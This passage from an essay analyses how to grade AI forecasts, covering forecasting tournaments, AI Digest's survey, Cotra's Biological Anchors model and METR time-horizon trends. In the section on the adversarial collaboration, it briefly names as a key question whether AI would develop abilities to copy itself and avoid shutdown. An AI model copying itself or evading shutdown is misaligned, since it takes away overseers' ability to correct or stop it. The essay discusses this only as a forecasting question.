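A more basic limit is that the test compares short-run accuracy with opinions about 2100, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%, every skilled forecaster says 5%, and half of the unskilled ones say 1% while the other half say 9%. Skill carries over perfectly, but the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero because the unskilled forecasters' errors cancel out. Detecting this skill would require checking whether accurate forecasters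 agree with each other more closely than inaccurate ones do. The near-zero result therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, only that we can't use this particular record to decide whom to believe.

Someone worried about AI could also fairly object that the overall score mixes subjects. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about AI in the long run and more accurate about it in the short run, so scoring only the AI questions would put the experts ahead. That deserves some weight, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But the four results in the table all depend on how quickly language models improved, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. They also didn't involve an AI system trying to harm anyone.

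Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the worried participants expected AI to become dangerous only after the short-run questions had closed. In either case, scores on the short-run questions do little to distinguish them from everyone else.

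### How much the answers in 2030 will settle

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. A yes would seriously damage the superforecasters' record on AI, but it might do little to settle the argument about catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt in spring 2023 to find questions whose answers would change participants' minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for such questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median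 worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%.

The participants estimated that one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many other AI capabilities take up most of the public debate, but they did not seem to matter much to either group.

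The worried group and the sceptics already agreed on AI's capabilities. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the 5% may not apply to anyone else. It was also a prediction about how they would react, and people who see an AI system evade shutdown may react more strongly than they expected. Still, the people having the argument didn't think benchmark results would show who is right about extinction.

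### From test scores to revenue and public opinion

AI Digest's survey of 421 people allows a better test of whether accuracy on one subject carries over to another, because the same people forecast benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half expected that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

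| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
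| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced after some people had already answered.)

The respondents were close on most benchmarks but missed both measures of AI's effects. Revenue was nearly twice as high as they expected, and public concern was less than a third as high. They therefore had no general tendency to exaggerate or play down AI's effects, but knew less about them than about benchmarks. The miss on public concern was only 1.4 percentage points. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a round 1% or 2% for that question without much thought. A few respondents went above 5% because they expected job losses to alarm the public.

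The benchmark forecasts were also somewhat less impressive than the table suggests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The nearly perfect figure of 40% comes from combining the two groups.

Forecasts of what AI can do are hard to separate fully from forecasts of how people will behave. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", largely because they doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help.

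The survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a reader might "naively" conclude that the world is on track for 2030.

The same survey provides a good reason to doubt this conclusion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and people who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. That difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). The benchmark results therefore fit both groups' timelines about equally well.

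Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI contrasts him with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and says they differ in large part over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark in the survey and still have timelines that are decades apart.

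The survey included few people like Erdil, though. Since 90% of respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group expected them in the 2030s. Someone who expected them in 2080 might have done much worse on the benchmarks, or much better on public concern.

### Faster models and a changed economy

The political commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the people who made the first prediction have clearly been right, after AI repeatedly did things that others had said it never would. But he finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result, and asks where the growth and job losses are.

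Economists separate the two predictions in much the same way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, to forecast the US economy, first with no assumptions about AI and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that progress would be moderate or rapid. Yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%.

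Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked experts for economic forecasts under different scenarios for AI progress. They found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than about how fast AI would improve. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for growth rose to 3.5%, with an 80% interval for 2050 from 1% to 7%. Knowing exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore have resolved only the smaller part of the disagreement.

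Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the economists expected only about 6% even if progress was rapid. If AI turns out as capable as Amodei expects, he will have been right and those who doubted the technology wrong, but hardly any of these economists' doubts depended on AI being less capable. They gave other reasons, such as shortages of energy and chips and the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. They may be wrong, but nobody can grade their forecasts until 2030, and the rapid scenario has no historical precedent.

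*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) offers another explanation for the gap, using an economic model of how people and AI systems combine into firms. People have different strengths and weaknesses, so a well-chosen team can cover for each member's weaknesses, while copies of one AI model all share the same ones. A team of people can therefore outcompete an AI that is more competent than they are. Benchmarks usually score one system on separate tasks, so they would not measure this advantage.

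Sceptics should be cautious too, because in the model, market structure can change in one direction and then reverse as AI improves. So someone who correctly predicted small economic effects up to 2026 can't simply extend that forecast to 2030, even if the underlying theory is right.

### Whether revenue is a counterexample

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Customers pay for things they find useful, and revenue grew faster than even the survey's unusually optimistic respondents expected.

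Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark and "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion. She called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. She forecast $110 billion for December 2026, but by Todd's count OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100 billion in July.

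Part of the 2025 miss came from the survey form. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the real total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

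Not everyone with short timelines guessed too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. The review *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* counts this against him because the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed his figure only months later, so the verdict depended heavily on the review's date.

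Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who argue that AI will spread through society much as electricity did, have the best reply to the argument from revenue. They wrote about adoption, but their reasoning also applies to revenue. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes four stages. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change. Most of the benefits and disruption come at the last stage, but a company can sell many subscriptions while its customers are still at the third.

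They also distinguish deployment, meaning that people have access to a tool, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

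Those figures are from 2025 or before, and surveys of individuals can miss the heaviest use. *AI is not normal technology* objects that one of the pair's measures of adoption leaves out businesses and software that call AI models directly. Revenue figures do include that use, which is a good reason to take them seriously. LEAP's forecasters also underestimated how much AI would be used at work in 2025, so the underestimate wasn't limited to revenue.

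Revenue seems to be a counterexample to the claim that AI enthusiasts always overestimate how useful AI will be, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs or growth. Even if all of the $30.4 billion had come from the United States, it would have equalled about 0.1% of US GDP. A forecaster who predicted revenue correctly has shown some understanding of what businesses will buy, but still has to explain why those purchases will put people out of work.

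Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to grade. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is consistent, and they kept to it even when GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay surged. But when the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025, which is too vague to score. A figure for the share of working hours that people spend using AI would have been far easier to check.

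### When politics decides the outcome

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that skill at technical forecasting will soon count for less. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over the market.) Some people earned their reputations while the future of AI depended mostly on what the models could do. They predicted it well by taking steady trends seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will now matter more. In Nardo's view, nobody can extend a trend line to find out whether the US and China will negotiate, how the public will respond to a serious accident, or whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

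The record so far mostly supports the view that a forecaster who is right about technical questions may still be wrong about political ones. Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 were much more accurate than his political ones, and Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

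Kokotajlo's explanation of one of his failed forecasts shows why trends are less reliable in politics than in computing. He told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to build a separate internet in response. Instead, the companies mostly stopped, and some switched to supporting Donald Trump. Computing power has grown for decades without a comparable reversal.

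But Kokotajlo rejects the claim that he generally overestimates AI's effects on society, and thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He notes that his story had no GDP growth from AI in 2026, and that it had hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots, when he says the number is already in the billions. In AI Digest's survey, he and his colleagues did relatively well on public concern, expecting less of it than most respondents did. They did worst on two technical benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. This is only a handful of people and questions, but it suggests that what these forecasters know and don't know divides less neatly than Nardo's two categories imply.

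Nardo's other piece of evidence is less convincing. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote one definite story over a weekend. It looked five years ahead and seemed precise because it gave no probabilities. *AI 2027* took a team months and looked only two years ahead, yet it came with broad ranges of dates and more than one ending. Nardo takes this to mean that the future has become harder to predict, but it could equally mean that the team stated its uncertainty more carefully.

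Even if Nardo is right, some forecasters may remain better than others. The original superforecasters showed lasting skill on geopolitical questions, and their weakness in the 2022 tournament was AI. So technical forecasters could estimate how capable AI will be, and people with good records in politics or economics could then forecast what would happen at each level of capability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did something close to this with their three scenarios. But at most one scenario will come true, so nobody will be able to grade the forecasts for the rest.

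## Finding the part of a forecast that failed

A forecast can miss because its structure was wrong, one of its inputs was wrong, its range was too narrow, or something happened that the forecaster had reasonably judged unlikely. The first three are reasons to change the method, but the last is just bad luck.

Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 was close on hardware speed but wrong about how much computing AI would need. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). But Moravec had assumed that a computer as fast as a brain would be enough. In modern machine learning, developers must first train a system, which takes vastly more computing than running it afterward.

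One miss can have two causes. On AI Digest's revenue question, the starting figure was outdated and the respondents' ranges were too narrow.

Bad luck is harder to establish from a single event, such as the Millennium Prize result to which LEAP's median expert had given 10%. But overreacting to bad luck can make later forecasts less accurate. If an expert's 10% forecasts do come true one time in ten, raising them all to 30% would worsen the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

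The other causes are easier to separate if the forecaster has shown their working. A grader can replace each input with its measured value and run the calculation again. If the answer is right, the inputs were wrong. If it is still wrong, the structure of the calculation was probably wrong. The grader can also check whether the measured values fell inside the ranges the forecaster gave. Few AI forecasts show enough working for this, but Ajeya Cotra's does.

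### How Cotra calculated a date

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, one of its researchers, when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Biological Anchors, forecasts the date by estimating when a developer will be able to afford the computing needed to train such an AI. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve, and the amount a developer can afford rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.

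Cotra estimated the computing needed by starting from the human brain, at very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed ten times as much for an AI, because engineers' designs seemed less efficient than the brain. Her main formula for the whole training run was

training operations = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ.

*F* is the number of operations per second of experience, about 10¹⁶. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network, about 3 × 10¹⁴. *K* and *α* describe how much more data a network needs as it grows. *H* is the horizon, or how much experience the AI needs to tell whether it did well, which is about a second for playing a slot machine and perhaps years for running a new company. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

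She used three horizons and added three other ways of estimating the total. Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), lists the weights she gave them.

| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
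| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(The weights add up to 90%, and the remainder went to none of the six.)

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so even 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more money than exists. By Alexander's account, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra later rounded the median to about 2050 in *Two-year update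 on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

### What the report card found

It is too early for a final judgment on the 2050 date, but we can already check the inputs behind it. In 2023 another researcher, Tom Davidson, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His median date was about ten years earlier than Cotra's. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's inputs.

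The key quantity in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Alexander puts the old forecasts at 3.6. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, though they ignored that training runs were getting longer. Their worst error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%, or a tripling.

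GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. The medium-horizon anchor is roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above that. The time to cross this distance is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of yearly growth:

12 / log 3.6 = 21.6 years, and 12 / log 10.7 = 11.7 years.

Counting from 2020, the faster rate gives 2032 and the slower one 2042. Neither matches Cotra's median of around 2050. Alexander's 3.6 for the old forecasts may be a mistake, because he gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical computing. Growth of about 2.5 times a year would give 2050. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at that rate, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to about the same.

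| Assumption about effective compute | Growth per year | Years to cross | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecasts, Crox's figure | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Old forecasts, Alexander's figure | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Crox's figure with only algorithms corrected | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured growth | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The discrepancy affects how much of the miss we can attribute to algorithms. Alexander writes that correcting this input alone would have brought the forecast very close. With Crox's figure, correcting it moves the date from 2050 to 2036, and the remaining four years of the error come from physical computing.

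The simple arithmetic also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate until the crossing. In the medium-horizon case, Cotra limited the total gain from better algorithms to about a thousandfold. Algorithms that improved threefold every year would reach that limit in a little over six years. If the limit held and physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year, the crossing would take about 16 years instead of 12. Getting 2032 therefore requires raising both the speed of algorithmic progress and its limit.

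### One study of image classifiers

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* summarises. They measured how much computing later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months.

Cotra chose a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as recognising images, while nobody can do that for transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but it moved her further from the right answer. The slower rate explains only part of the error, because the simple calculation still gives about 2044 with the study's rate.

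The bigger problem was that matching AlexNet had become easy. Progress looks slow on a task where researchers have already found most of the savings, and Alexander reports that later research found the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The same effect appears in chess. Alexander's 2022 review quotes figures from Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, comparing a modern chess program with the winner of the 1995 computer championship. Modern software could have won with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore seems to matter more when the target is winning in 1995, but software seems to matter much more when the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach that level with any amount of computing.

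There were warnings at the time. Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some other kinds of AI, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

Cotra also gave algorithmic progress a single rate for each anchor instead of a range. The only other systematic study she knew of was an older one by Katja Grace, which Christiano read as showing that compute requirements halved every 13 to 36 months. If Cotra had tried both ends of that range, the simple calculation would have given dates from 2042 to 2052. She would have seen that the input she had studied least could shift the date by ten years, which is a good reason to study it more.

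Even that range would have missed the true value, because tripling every year means a halving time of under eight months. To include it, she would also have had to allow for the chance that both studies were unrepresentative.

Changing a forecast's inputs one at a time shows which ones matter, while changing several at once can hide this. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed the weights on the anchors and several growth rates, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes didn't do much, but some of them offset each other. He assumed faster improvement in algorithms, which makes the date earlier, but also a slower fall in chip prices and a lower limit on what a developer would spend, which make it later.

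### Grading the critics

Judging by current expectations, Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. He never gave a full distribution, but wrote that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. His main reason was that developers would find a new route to AGI that used computing differently. He therefore thought the brain's computation was no better a guide than its energy use of 20 watts.

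In Alexander's view, no such route has appeared. The largest change since 2020 was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he doesn't consider big enough to count. Someone could reasonably disagree, since Yudkowsky didn't define how new a paradigm had to be.

Yudkowsky allowed for one exception. He wrote that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route that some researchers already knew, but then Cotra's model would have failed in some other way. Alexander gives him credit for this either-or argument, and it deserves some because it ruled out a late date. But the argument would have held with or without a new paradigm, so its success is only weak evidence for his theory of how AI develops.

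His best criticism was more specific. Cotra's rate of progress in algorithms implied that researchers could have matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using only methods from before 2017 and about twice the computing, which he found absurd. He was arguing that progress on hard tasks had been much faster than the image study suggested, and he was questioning exactly the right input. He was less successful with one example, doubting that "mixture of experts", a way of dividing a network into specialised parts, would go anywhere. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* lists improvements to it among the techniques that made DeepSeek's models cheaper to train.

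Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report didn't make. He had also argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that the method was for putting bounds on the date. That is a fair defence of the method, and he made it before the new data came in. But it does little to defend the lower end of Cotra's forecast, since she gave only a 10% chance to the years before 2031.

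Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, aimed his main criticism at the wrong part of Cotra's model. He argued that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander replies that this hasn't mattered much, because AI seems on track to reach human level before Moore's law fails. But Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers, which was the model's weak point. He deserves credit for finding it, though he said only that readers should trust her dates less, not that the dates were too late.

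Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the most useful criticism. In 2022 he wrote that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for important quantities, including algorithmic progress. He also thought algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. His own version of the model had a median of 2036.

Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra but still underestimated the speed of algorithmic progress by more than half. He assumed that compute requirements halved every 1.3 to 1.6 years, when the measured figure was under eight months. He also assumed slower hardware progress than Cotra had, which he later said was probably a mistake. His version kept single-number estimates, and he widened only his personal forecast, by judgement. Even so, the change he recommended to Cotra would have helped.

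### Whether new inputs can rescue a model

Alexander finds the history encouraging. He argues that Cotra had the right framework and that, after two corrections, it gives a date people now find plausible. His argument has some merit. Cotra had said in advance which measurements would matter, so the forecast could be corrected in a way that a vague one can't. Epoch AI measured how fast computing and algorithms were improving without needing to know what date would result.

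The objection is that a model with enough adjustable inputs can give any date. With the original growth rate of 2.5, the model gives 2030 if transformative AI was four orders of magnitude away in 2020 instead of twelve. With the measured rate, it gives 2060 if the distance was 41 orders of magnitude. Cotra's anchors spanned 13 orders of magnitude, which left plenty of room to choose. Yudkowsky mocked the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that had produced the traditional answer of thirty years away. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030. One critic responded that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters probably start with an intuition about the date.

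When Crox repaired Davidson's model, Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved its forecast from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to around 2030, Crox also had to estimate how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already do. He chose 2.5%, from a range of 1% to 10% that he admitted was hard to ground in data. This cut the computing needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000. The second change deserves less credit than the first because it was largely a judgement rather than a measurement.

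The measurements are uncertain too. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a 2024 study of language models which found that the computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If physical computing grows 3.6 times a year, that interval puts the crossing between 2029 and 2035. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. It finds that the computing needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. If we used those rates from 2023 onwards, the crossing would come between late 2026 and 2028.

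A more basic problem with crediting the repaired model for 2030 is that transformative AI hasn't arrived. The new date agrees only with what many people currently expect, and they may have based those expectations on the same Epoch AI figures.

The anchors allow a test of the model's structure, which Epoch AI describes as treating computing as a key bottleneck. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ in about 2025 without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was too low. It would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2031 and the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ in 2037. Growth may well slow before then. Crox estimates that, to keep up the pace, the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres around 2030. But if effective compute passes the evolution anchor and AI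 still can't do most human work, changing the growth rate won't fix the model.

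## Asking how one could have changed one's mind sooner

The image-classifier study that misled Ajeya Cotra in 2020 also reported faster gains for some other kinds of AI, so she could have questioned her estimate without waiting for Epoch AI's measurements. People reviewing a failed forecast usually stop once they know the right answer, but it is often more useful to work out how early they could have reached it and what habit would have helped, because they can use the habit again.

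### The question and the exercise

When Eliezer Yudkowsky finishes a long chain of thought, he asks how he could have reached the same conclusion by a shorter route. When something surprises him, he asks what change to his model or his way of thinking would have let him predict it better "without predicting a bunch of other things worse". He described this practice in a Twitter thread, which mesaoptimizer (2024) reposted on LessWrong as *How could I have thought that faster?*

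That condition rules out most of the lessons people draw from a wrong forecast. One commenter gives the example of a gambler who bets on 32 and the ball lands on 23. Concluding "I should have bet on 23" is useless, but "I should have noticed that this bet loses money on average" would help next time. It helps more if the gambler can name the moments when he nearly noticed, such as when his partner tried to explain it to him. Another commenter, Olli Järviniemi, suggests also asking how one could have reached the conclusion with less information. Järviniemi adds that "there is not much I could have done better" may be true, but that people should conclude it only after thinking about it.

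Raymond Arnold, who designs pages for LessWrong, turned the question into a routine in *The “Think It Faster” Exercise*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Write down the steps you actually took, in order.
2. Write down the fewest steps that an impossibly clever person could have taken.
3. Cut wasted steps from the first list, and add steps to the second until it no longer looks like magic.
4. Name the skills or principles that would have put you on the shorter route, and the moments when you nearly took it.
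5. Pick a task from the coming week where the same principle might help, plan how to remember it, and predict whether the plan will work.

Arnold once spent three days on a page design before a colleague produced a much better one in 20 minutes. He decided the most achievable improvement would have been to try the simplest design first, and to take seriously his feeling that his own page was slightly hard to read.

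Neither man offers evidence beyond personal experience that this works, and Yudkowsky allows that it may work only for him. One commenter objects that although solving a mathematics problem teaches him something, he would still have to try a bunch of things on the next one. That seems right for puzzles, but forecasters can more easily reuse what they learn because they face much the same question every year.

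A forecaster can adapt the exercise by listing the public evidence, with dates, up to the day of the forecast. They then find the earliest date on which a careful reader would have given a different number, look for someone who did, and read that person's reasons. Finally, they write down a general rule that would have caught the error. "Expect 54 hours instead of 24" is not a general rule, because it applies to only one question.

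### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was about 40 hours.

In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, after first saying 14.5 hours and then correcting a bug. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

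Cotra also worked out what she should have said in January. If a horizon starts at five hours and doubles every *d* days, after a year it is 5 × 2^(365/*d*) hours. The result depends heavily on which period is used to estimate the doubling time. She noticed that she should have started counting on 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and the last column includes that correction.

| Period used | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | Counting from 24 November |
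|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Both of the faster trends end above Cotra's 80th percentile. She says she took the 118-day figure "pretty seriously" in January, but she had given the result it implied less than a 20% chance. She had not done the calculation and had been using a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. The still faster pace of 2025 had mostly not occurred to her.

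All of this evidence was available on 14 January. METR's original paper included the 118-day figure, and METR's published results showed the pace of 2025. Someone else soon read those results correctly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR updated its tasks at the end of January, put growth at about ten times a year, which would take a five-hour time horizon to 50 hours in a year. But its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, so the post is only partly an example of a better forecast.

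Cotra concluded that she would have forecast better using the trend from the previous year rather than the previous seven. Her new guess is consistent with this. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the three trends reach about 35, 83 and 102 hours by the end of December.

It may be impossible to say exactly how wrong the January forecast was. METR has warned since May that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and Cotra predicted in January that a horizon at her 80th percentile would be too long to measure accurately. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest evaluations of public models.

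The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A 100-hour horizon on Cotra's kind of software task would therefore be weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

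### Todd's two mistakes

Benjamin Todd made a similar error a year earlier. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the old trend, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress then followed the faster trend. Cotra's 24 hours looks much the same, since it is close to the proportional midpoint between 16 and 43 hours, about 27.

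If both trends are equally likely, a forecaster can reasonably put the median between them, at 27 hours. But the outcome will probably be near 16 or near 43 hours, so the range has to extend past both. Cotra's range included the slow trend but stopped just short of the fast one. Forecasters should also change the weight they give each trend as results come in. A forecaster who is still halfway between the two after a year of results has probably not been using those results.

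Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He hadn't fully appreciated that it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

Suppose a benchmark score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who adds two points a year expects 10% three years later. Someone who expects the score to double each year gets 32%, but that forecast will soon pass 100%. Extrapolating the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is safer. The odds roughly double between 2% and 4%, and three more years at that rate give 26%.

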